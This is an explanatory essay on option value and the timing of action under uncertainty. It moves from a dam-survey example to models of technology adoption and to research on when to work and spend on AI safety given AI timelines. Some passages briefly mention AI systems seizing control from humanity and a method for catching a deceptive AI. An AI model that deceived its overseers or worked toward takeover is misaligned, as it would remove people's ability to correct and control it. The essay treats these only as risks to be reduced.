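If the town waits for the survey, there is a 70% chance that it finds no crack and spends nothing on reinforcement. (The survey is free here, to keep the sums short.) If there is a crack and the survey finds it in time, the town loses 40 million, half on the work and half on the remaining damage. If the dam fails first, the town loses 100 million. If *h* is the chance that a cracked dam fails before the survey ends, the average cost of waiting is 0.3 × (40(1 − *h*) + 100*h*), or 12 + 18*h* million. That is below 26 million as long as *h* is below 78%, so the town should wait for the survey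 even if a cracked dam is more likely than not to fail first.

That threshold looks alarmingly high until one compares the two possible mistakes. A town that acts now has a 70% chance of wasting 20 million, an average waste of 14 million. A town that waits makes a mistake only if the crack is real and the dam also fails early, and then it loses 60 million more than it would have lost with a timely warning. In general, if *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss without protection, *C* the cost of protection and *r* the loss that remains after protection, the two mistakes are equally costly on average when

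*C*(1 − *p*) = *p* × *h* × (*L* − *C* − *r*).

Solving for *h* gives the threshold:

*h*\* = *C*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(*L* − *C* − *r*)).

If the engineers raise their estimate of the probability of a crack from 30% to 60%, the threshold falls from 78% to 22%. It falls because the town is less likely to waste money on a sound dam and more likely to lose the whole 100 million if it waits.

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, which Christian Traeger compares in *What's the Option?* (2013). With a 30% chance of a crack and an *h* of 50%, waiting costs 21 million. Environmental economists measure how much the town gains, once it has decided to wait, from being able to use the survey's result. Without that result, its best course after waiting would be never to reinforce, which costs 30 million, so learning is worth 9 million. Economists who study investment measure how much waiting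 saves compared with the best choice the town could commit to today, which is reinforcing at 26 million, so they value waiting at 5 million. By either measure, the town should wait. Traeger shows that a step is worth taking at once only if its expected value, here 4 million, exceeds everything the town could gain by postponing it, here 9 million.

The town could also lower the water in the reservoir during the survey, which would cost 3 million and halve the damage if the dam failed in the meantime. This is a preparation because it leaves open whether to reinforce the dam. The average cost becomes 3 + 0.3 × (40(1 − *h*) + 50*h*), or 15 + 3*h*. Even if a cracked dam were certain to fail before the survey ended, the average would be 18 million, well below the 26 million for reinforcing now. Lowering the water also costs less on average than simply waiting if *h* exceeds 20%.

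| Average cost in millions | 30% chance of a crack: *h* = 10% | *h* = 50% | *h* = 90% | 60% chance of a crack: *h* = 10% | *h* = 50% | *h* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce now | 26 | 26 | 26 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Never reinforce | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait for the survey | 13.8 | 21 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 42 | 56.4 |
| Lower the water and wait | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 27.6 | 30 | 32.4 |

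Few real preparations would prevent half the damage for as little as 3 million. But at a 30% chance of a crack, lowering the water would still beat reinforcing now for every value of *h*, even if it prevented only a quarter of the damage. At a 60% chance, the town should reinforce the dam straight away once *h* passes 83%, even if lowering the water still costs only 3 million.

American health officials faced a similar decision in 1976, when they had to choose whether to vaccinate the country against a flu that might never spread. They had no survey that was sure to tell them whether it would.

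### Research that cannot change the decision

Waiting is valuable only if the town might learn something that changes what it does. Reinforcing the dam is better than never reinforcing it whenever the chance of a crack is above 25%. Suppose the survey could only move the engineers' estimate from 30% to either 26% or 34%. The town would reinforce the dam in both cases, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Graham-Tomasi makes the general point that the prospect of learning should not affect a decision if it isn't possible to find out that the decision is wrong. People who ask for more research before acting should therefore be able to name a result that would change their minds.

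The survey may also fail to produce an answer. Suppose *h* is 50%. If the survey produces an answer, waiting costs 21 million on average, as before. If it doesn't, reinforcing late would cost 35 million on average, because the dam may already have collapsed and the town may still be paying to reinforce a sound one. The town would then do better never to reinforce, which would cost 30 million on average. For waiting to beat the 26 million cost of acting now, the survey needs at least a 44% chance of producing an answer. A proposal to wait until we know more is therefore much weaker if the person making it hasn't commissioned a survey.

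In the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (2023), the user MichaelA argues that delay can be better than acting now only if better information might arrive or the action itself might become more beneficial later.

### When both the harm and the spending are permanent

Option value favours protecting the forest in the first example, because the government cannot undo the harm, but it favours delaying protection in the dam example, because the town cannot get its money back. Climate policy involves both problems. According to the OECD chapter, a country can't recover what it spends on cutting emissions, and it can't easily reverse the warming if it doesn't cut them.

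In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". He notes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs only one way. If a company drills for oil in Alaska five years late, nobody gets those five years of oil back. Both sides of almost any dispute can therefore call the other side's choice irreversible. To make progress, they have to ask how hard each choice would be to undo.

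Economists have found that the prospect of learning more can justify either stronger or weaker action now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which a country that invests in pollution control can't quickly scale it back if the damage turns out to be small. In that model, expecting to learn more is a reason for weaker controls today. The paper also cites work by Alistair and David Ulph, who found that in some situations the prospect of learning could justify higher emissions now, even in a textbook model of global warming.

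Reversibility also comes in degrees. MichaelA gives the example of campaigners who draw politicians' attention to an issue and later regret it. They can stop campaigning, and the issue may slip down the agenda as other issues take priority. Or the politicians might have noticed it a few years later anyway, so the campaign's lasting effect would be small. Either possibility would make the campaign more reversible than it first looks, though the campaigners would be unwise to count on it.

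### When expected knowledge is a reason to start earlier

Gollier and colleagues study harm that builds up with exposure. For example, someone eats fish from a lake that may contain mercury, and will get lab results next month. They must decide whether the coming results are a reason to eat less fish this month. Mercury stays in the body, so the more fish they eat now, the more they will have to cut back later if the news is bad. On the other hand, they could eat as usual now and adjust when they know more.

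The prospect of results makes the future look better on average, because the person will be able to match their diet to the facts, and this is a reason to relax now. It also makes the future more variable, because they may end up eating freely or hardly at all, and this is a reason to hold back now. Which effect is stronger depends on the person's risk aversion, which is how much they dislike uncertainty, and their prudence, which is how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save or hold back today. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, Gollier and colleagues show that better information calls for earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

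If *v* is the value a person gets from consumption, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. Economists often use a family of preferences with a single number, *γ*, called relative risk aversion. At consumption *x*, these preferences have risk aversion of *γ*/*x* and prudence of (*γ* + 1)/*x*, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion when *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or *γ* < 1. When *γ* is exactly 1, a person gains equally from every doubling of consumption, and the two effects cancel out.

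Nobody knows whether *γ* is above or below 1 for real people. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the returns on shares would require a value of about 30. In their simulation with *γ* at 0.5, moving from no information to the most information they considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not clean up past exposure. With *γ* at 2 and again no way to clean up past exposure, a little more information could lower or raise early consumption, depending on how much people already expected to learn.

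Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. They trace it to a 1980 result by Larry Epstein, which gives conditions under which better information makes the best first step larger or smaller. When those conditions fail, his result doesn't determine which, so a high *γ* doesn't prove that learning favours delay. Narain and colleagues think that the case for keeping options open holds widely, and that the exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. Even if they are right, the fact that scientists will soon know more doesn't by itself show that prevention should start today.

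### Adopting a technology while its harms come to light

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the same approach to technologies such as generative AI. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

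A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to strike soon, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much it would lose if it were. As time passes without a disaster, people have more reason to think none is coming. For example, suppose they start with a 30% belief that the technology is dangerous, and expect a dangerous one to cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten quiet years their belief should fall to about 14%, and after twenty to about 5%. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where the technology could do the least damage. Under fairly weak conditions, it should speed up only when people have become confident that the technology is safe.

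Acemoglu and Lensman find that, when the possible damage is large, faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. It also puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. In the short run, however, faster improvement can favor faster adoption, because the new technology quickly becomes better than the old one.

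In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too quickly if they didn't pay for all the damage they caused. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct that. If governments can't set such taxes, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that these conclusions depend on the model's assumptions.

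The most important assumption here is that people learn about the harms at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), and examines what happens if harms appear only in real use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and a government thinks there is a 35% chance that it is. Adopting it fully for one period loses 0.4 on average. But the government then knows whether the technology is harmful, and has a 65% chance of gaining 1 in the next period by continuing to use it. Ignoring discounting, the trial is worth 0.25 overall, so it makes sense to adopt the technology, in part to find out whether it is harmful.

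This works only if the government can stop. When it can't, Gans finds that the reason for caution returns, and even an optimist may do best to adopt the technology only in part. The two models therefore suit different harms. Laboratory tests can show whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, but not what chatbots do to employment across a country. Schools are an especially awkward case because the effects on pupils may appear only after years of use, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might then find it impossible to give the technology up.

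A small trial can sometimes avoid this dilemma. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), by Gaurav Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, models a company that can install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, much the same comparison the town made about lowering its reservoir. Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full installation, if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. The model is theoretical and covers only one company's profits, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

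### How a short timeline shrinks the option to wait

In the dam example, *h* depends on how soon a cracked dam would fail and how long the survey takes. Suppose the engineers think there is a 30% chance of a crack. If a cracked dam has a 10% chance of failing each year, waiting is better than reinforcing now as long as the survey takes less than about 14 years. If the yearly chance of failure is 40%, the limit is just under three years. With a 60% chance of a crack, the limit is about two years and five months at the 10% failure rate and about six months at the 40% rate.

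A short timeline for AI likewise raises *h*, the chance that the technology arrives before anyone has found out how dangerous it is, but doesn't change *p*, the probability that it is dangerous.

Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the passage of time alone can change the decision, because the hazard rises from 28% in the present American presidential term to 49% in the next. Suppose an official thinks there is a 45% chance that the AI Kokotajlo forecasts would be disastrous without protection, faces the same costs as the town, and needs one full term to find out. Acting is then better than waiting only if the hazard is above 41%. The official should therefore wait now but act by January 2029, even if the 45% estimate hasn't changed.

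However, a preparation as good as lowering the reservoir would be better still in both terms. It would cost about 22 in the present term, compared with 26 for waiting and 29 for acting, and about 23 in the next term, compared with 31 for waiting. As the timeline shortens, the cost of waiting rises quickly without preparation but hardly at all with it.

Faster progress may also help people learn faster, as Karnofsky found once AI systems were strong enough to experiment on. If the yearly chance that the AI arrives doubles from 20% to 40% but the research takes two years instead of four, the chance that it arrives before the research is finished rises only from 59% to 64%. Slowing the technology would lower that chance, as long as the research didn't slow with it.

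This calculation leaves out the years of research and the political opportunities that can also be lost through delay, and it assumes that preparations take effect at once. A reservoir may take weeks to drain, so if the dam fails on the second day, the town will get almost nothing for the 3 million it spent.

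## Which kinds of work should come early

Preparations can take years to produce results. Someone preparing for transformative AI has to choose between doing research, training for a job, raising money and recruiting other people, and the best order depends partly on how much time is left.

### Ord's five effects

Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) His first reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may find out afterwards that AI was not the largest risk, that her part of the problem hardly mattered,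 or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She could not reasonably have known this when she started, but she would have achieved more by working later.

Other effects favour an early start. Course setting does more good the sooner it happens. If a community is training specialists in one risk when it needs people with general skills, each year of delay adds more specialists it doesn't need. Self-improvement also brings benefits for longer when it comes early, which is why people usually go to university at the start of a career. Growth favours an early start too, since an hour spent raising money or recruiting can produce many hours of work later. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred, though he warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

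The last effect is serial depth, meaning that some work has stages that must follow one another. A builder can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth, however many workers there are. Research with many such stages therefore has to start early. Ord was least certain about this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

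Ord thought that research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. He judged these figures plausible but did not calculate them. He recommended more work on direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real, or that makes a subject respectable enough to attract academics.

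### How the advice has aged

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay about 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. His current median of 2038 is for transformative AI, a different milestone, but it is only slightly earlier than the survey's overall median. The time remaining has shortened mostly because twelve years have passed.

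The case for growth has weakened the most. A movement that grows by 20% a year is 95 times larger after 25 years, which is close to Ord's figure of a hundred hours gained for each hour spent. It is only nine times larger after twelve years, and two and a half times larger after five. Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years.

Nearsightedness also matters less now, because researchers can experiment on stronger AI systems than Karnofsky had in 2021. Ord wanted people to spend the decade ending in 2024 mainly on direction, skills and growth, so even a reader who follows his original schedule should now be doing more direct research.

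Much of his reasoning still holds. Money, political influence and general skills are useful even if people prepared for the wrong danger, and a field heading in the wrong direction should still change course as soon as possible. A movement that doubles in four years may still be worth building, though building it is no longer ten times as valuable as direct work. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again in 2026, one reader complained that people had repeatedly taken talent and resources away from projects that were growing well.

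Research that needs twenty years because each step depends on the last can be worth starting even when there may be only ten. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand even a very incomplete research programme to AI systems able to continue it. This depends on people being able to trust those systems with safety research before the danger arrives.

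### Extra effort for early dates

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Ord that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more direct research early. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives in ten.

He assumed that nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, so it might take ten researchers or ten thousand. On that assumption, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success. Going from ten researchers to twenty helps as much as going from a thousand to two thousand, so each extra person does about a hundred times as much good in the smaller group.

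To compare work aimed at an early arrival with work aimed at a late one, Cotton-Barratt multiplied

The value of work done today to prepare for an early arrival, relative to a late one, is the product of how much more likely the early arrival is, how much more relevant today's work is to it, and how many times more effort the late arrival will receive.

He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counting the next 20 years as early and the 50 after that as late. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at the early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at the late one, even though his colleagues thought the late arrival four to five times as likely.

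Cotton-Barratt then assumed the opposite about growth, that extra work today attracts more work until AI arrives. In that model, only the probabilities and the work already done matter, and work aimed at the late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. Estimates of how much effort the late arrival would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times the effort for the early one, so one colleague's figures could support preparing for the early arrival and another's could support preparing for the late one.

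One form of hedging is to put more effort into an early scenario than its probability alone would warrant, because people are least prepared for it. Cotton-Barratt saw why people might do too little of this. If AI probably won't come soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for an early arrival will probably look foolish afterwards. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, so it now includes a good share of the probability on Ord's timeline.

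### What success is worth at each date

A project's leverage for a given date is the good it would do if AI came then. One values the project by multiplying its leverage for each date by the probability of that date and adding the results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which William MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote and describe as a rough research note, questions the common assumption that leverage is highest for the earliest dates, when few people would be prepared and the danger would be greater.

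They imagine three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to do it, in a world much like the present one, with no binding international agreement on the technology. By 2035, people would have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level, and China might be ahead. By 2045, they consider China and the United States about equally likely to lead. They also expect that if automation comes later, AI will improve more slowly afterwards, which would give institutions longer to respond.

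In their account, people can improve the outcome by reducing the risk of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, or by making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing anyone from using AI to stage a coup. If *P* is the probability of avoiding a takeover and *V* is the value of the future without one, the expected value of the future is *P* × *V*. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × *V*, so it is worth more when *V* is higher, just as a surgeon who saves a patient's life does more good if the patient is otherwise healthy.

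MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *V* for the three dates. For simplicity, they assumed that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that four things have to go right to reach such a future. Each percentage in the table is conditional on there having been no takeover and on everything in the rows above having gone well.

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
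|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Society doesn't settle on bad values or fail to reach good compromises | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
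| Published value of *V* | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's percentages for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2045 still comes last on her figures.)

Taylor's 0.27 for 2035 is 1.29 times her 0.21 for 2027, so reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as reducing it by 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario. If both dates are equally likely, a person should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more there. MacAskill's figures, 0.068 and 0.044, give a threshold of about 54%. His figures are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he doubts that enough people with good values would have power. This doubt makes little difference to the threshold, which depends only on the ratio between the figures for the two dates.

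They rate 2035 as the best year because they fear that a sudden change in 2027 could leave a handful of people in control, and that by 2045 an authoritarian government would be more likely to lead.

But the ranking is fragile. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two factors, on values and compromises. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about his for the last one. If Taylor's two guesses for 2027 had each been eight percentage points higher, 2027 would have ranked above 2035. She and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the shortest timeline first. They think their main contribution is the idea that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

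### Why researchers and funders get different advice

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately may well pass the 29% or 54% threshold, and should aim for the earlier dates. If AI research is automated by 2027, there will be too few such people and no time to train more.

Money is less useful at short notice. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because new organisations have to hire and train people first. With more time, funders can build those organisations gradually. They may also reach a period when AI systems can do research as well as people but remain under human control, and could then pay for a great deal of safety work without recruiting anyone. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to aim closer to 2035.

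They also expect resources to grow. Their community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, which over eight years would make it two to six times larger. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, though, each extra person or dollar would then do less good, and governments might have taken over much of the work.

MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people who want to improve futures without a takeover focus on longer timelines, such as AI arriving in 2045. This work is wasted if a takeover happens, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later. They are unsure whether extra time would also help these people achieve more. People doing this work would understand the problems better, but they might have less influence over whoever was building the AI. Many people in AI safety work at or with today's leading companies, and that access would be much less useful if a government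 project or a Chinese company moved ahead.

### The case for the early years

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists arguments for acting on short and long timelines and finds those for short ones slightly stronger. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to help, so each of them matters more. It is also easier to predict who will build the AI and how, which helps people choose useful work. And people can usually switch to longer projects if AI turns out to be further away, but they can't easily switch out of a half-finished one when AI is about to arrive. Recruiting is an exception, because people can't make up for twenty years of missed growth at the end.

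His list also includes reasons to plan for later dates. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years, some international agreements may need many steps, and a future American government may be more open to regulating AI than the present one. Like MacAskill and Taylor, he thinks the very best futures may be easier to reach with more time to prepare.

Two arguments on the list depend on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI arrives early, and the risk of disaster is 40% if it does but only 5% if it arrives later. The early arrival then accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total danger, so people who mainly want to prevent disaster should concentrate on it. Suppose instead that disaster is 99% certain after an early arrival and 60% likely after a late one. More work aimed at an early arrival may then achieve very little,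 just as a football team six goals down gains almost nothing from scoring once, while a team that is level may win with a single goal. People who agree about when AI is likely to arrive can therefore have good reason to prepare for different dates if they disagree about the danger.

Delaney suggests aiming at the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will have arrived. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's curve and roughly 2033 on Ord's. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic, since in theory people should consider every date and weight it by its probability.

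One reply to Ord's Forethought essay makes the stronger claim that most people should focus on short timelines. Its author expects work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI comes late, but thinks work aimed at a late date is less likely to help if AI comes early. The argument is convincing for some kinds of work. A method for catching a deceptive AI would be useful in 2028 and probably still useful in 2035, while a plan to recruit school pupils could do very little by 2028. The argument is less convincing for public campaigns, because missed deadlines can cause trouble for them.

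In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin proposes asking when the most important decisions about AI will be made, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. (Multiplier is a newsletter from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Some of those decisions may come years before transformative AI and others years after it. Levin starts from an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places 15% of the decisions' importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

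Levin then adjusts for leverage. He triples the share before 2029 because he expects the problem to be neglected and easier to predict in that period. He leaves the two middle shares unchanged and divides the last by three. After rescaling to total 100%, the shares are 44, 24, 19 and 13%, which moves the early period from the smallest share to the largest. Levin took the multipliers from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and he says they may be "totally wrong".

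### Whether to spend two years on a degree

Levin applies his method to a two-year master's degree in public policy, running from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would let the student achieve 40% more each year from 2029 through 2036 and would make no difference after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the student would achieve the same amount with or without the degree, because five years at 1.4 times the usual rate equal seven years of ordinary work.

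On Greenblatt's estimate, someone who goes straight to work is present for 60% of the importance up to the end of 2036, for a score of 60. Someone who takes a degree first misses the first 15% but has 1.4 times as much effect during the other 45%, for a slightly higher score of 63. After Levin's adjustment for leverage, going straight to work scores 87 and taking the degree scores 60.

That reversal depends on the multiplier of three for the early period. If it were 1.2, the two choices would tie. At three, the degree would have to double the student's yearly achievement to be worth the time.

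Levin also assumes that a person would have as much influence in 2027 as in 2035. That is doubtful for a newcomer, since 80,000 Hours notes that a fresh graduate has much less leverage than a senior official. If someone in an entry-level job had only a third of their usual influence in the first two years, this would cancel the multiplier of three, and the degree would again be the better choice.

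MacAskill and Taylor's figures can lead to a different answer. Suppose that AI research becomes fully automated at the end of either 2027 or 2035, and that each year of ordinary work before then reduces the risk of takeover by the same amount. If it happens in 2027, the student loses one year of work. If it happens in 2035, the student works for seven years at 1.4 times the usual rate. That equals 9.8 ordinary years, 0.8 more than the nine worked by someone without the degree.

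Multiplying by Taylor's values gives a loss of 0.21 in the 2027 scenario and a gain of 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.22, in the other. If the two dates are equally likely, the expected loss and gain are almost equal. If 2027 has only a one-in-five chance, the gain is four times as likely as the loss, so the degree is worth taking unless a year's work would reduce the risk at least four times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the other.

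The two methods differ over whether the student can make up for the missed years. Levin treats the chance to influence decisions in 2027 and 2028 as lost, even if AI arrives much later. The calculation with Taylor's figures assumes that a better-trained person can make up the work as long as AI doesn't arrive first. Levin's method suits someone who hopes to influence a law that will probably come to a vote in 2028, and the other suits someone whose research would be just as useful in 2032.

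Both calculations also assume that the degree makes the student 40% more effective, which will vary from person to person. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that people should think more about how well they suit a particular PhD than about the median forecast. Levin is on a four-year leave from his own master's and will probably not go back, but he doesn't claim that nobody should take one.

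Ord is more favourable to slow projects. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they account for when AI might arrive, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He used to think it was too late for him to write another book, which would take about five years to have much effect. By his own forecast, though, AI has only a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

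Ord's past projects are encouraging. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge he launched with MacAskill in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members. But he chose examples that worked, and someone whose movement never grew would have less reason to write about it. The 80% also leaves out any extra value that direct work has now because so few people are doing it. Ord thinks this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late.

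### How quickly to spend the money

A funder who invests money now can spend more later, unless AI arrives first. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who spends some money on safety research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. In the model, the more research and influence the funder has built up when AI arrives, the better the chance of a good outcome.

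They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases as much as 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than about 3%. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best rate for the rest of that decade was about 25% a year if making AI safe was easy and 35% if it was hard. With a median of 2050, it was about 15% if the problem was easy but only 5 to 7% if it was hard.

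Difficulty had opposite effects because Cook and Corlouer assumed that a little preparation achieves almost nothing against a hard problem, that more preparation raises the chance of success steeply, and that the gains eventually level off. A funder who expects AI in 2050 can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but one who expects it in 2030 has to spend at once to try to reach it. In a few cases, the best strategy in the model was to save for a late arrival even when AI would probably come early, because the funder had little hope of success at the early date.

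This fits MacAskill and Taylor's advice better than it first appears, because a funder who aims at 2035 still has to start building organisations now, and can spend 12% of its capital this year and keep the rest. The spending schedule also matters less when the problem is hard and AI is further off. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improved the chance of success by about 39% when the median forecast for AI was 2030 and the problem was of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% when the median was 2050 and the problem was hard.

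Cook and Corlouer's model depends on funding continuing to grow. They assumed growth of 20% a year, falling to 8.5% over a decade, and named the FTX Foundation as one of the important funders. They published in October 2022, a month before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX accounted for $16.5 billion of the $46 billion that funders had committed to the wider effective altruism movement by 2021, according to a footnote in the forum version of MacAskill and Taylor's Forethought note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. Without FTX, the yearly growth in committed money since 2015 falls from 37% to 24%.

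### Dividing the work

In the interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord returned to his example of a town beside a volcano. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, which would leave no time to build defences. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, in case the eruption is ten years away. Ord prefers that people specialise rather than do both, as long as the whole group covers the range of possible dates.

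Some projects make sense only at one end of that range. Ord thinks starting a European alternative to the leading American AI projects would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away.

He thinks governments do far too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may now be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He admits he can't be sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they are working on. One commenter on his essay disagrees, complaining that researchers who study AI's other problems hardly ever ask how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

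Delaney also wants people to specialise according to what they can do and when. He thinks people who already work at leading AI companies or in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school pupils on longer ones, even if they all believed the same forecast.

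## Whether a short forecast argues for speed or for delay

People who accepted Karnofsky's forecast disagreed about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. His *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two frames behind this disagreement. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building powerful AI hastily, so people should discourage heavy investment in it and build trust between rival powers. In the "competition" frame, the main question is who builds it first, because the leading country or company may make many of the decisions that follow. People who hold this view may push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries.

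A short forecast makes both caution and competition more urgent. If the AI is five years away, that is all the time cautious people have to make it safe and competitive people have to get ahead of their rivals.

Karnofsky takes both the competition and caution frames seriously but worries that people are drawn to competition for poor reasons. Competing gives them something exciting and often lucrative to do, while caution mostly means holding back. People also get more animated about helping the good side beat the bad side than about avoiding a disaster nobody intended, and they tend to be overconfident about which side is good. They find it easier to fear a rival country than an AI system with its own objectives. The warning applies to anyone who works at a leading AI company, as Karnofsky now does.

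Speed and delay don't always match the two frames. A cautious person might want to hurry now so that one country gains a big enough lead to slow down later. Whether that makes sense depends on when extra time would help most, which several researchers tried to calculate in 2026.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Bypass surgery could kill the patient, but without it the patient will probably die within months. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the popular comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, because people will still die if they don't build it, whereas refusing to play the game keeps a person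 safe.

He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, he estimates that people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

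(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If a launch had a 90% chance of killing everyone, for example, people would still have an average of 140 years left.

The threshold is high mainly because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life today, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%.

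### How long to wait for a safer launch

Humanity could also launch later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by the same fraction each year, but people continue to die while they wait. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). To maximise life expectancy, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

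*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

which takes (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) years. If the risk is already lower than *p*\*, they should launch at once. Beyond that point, another year of research would save less life than the year's ordinary deaths would cost.

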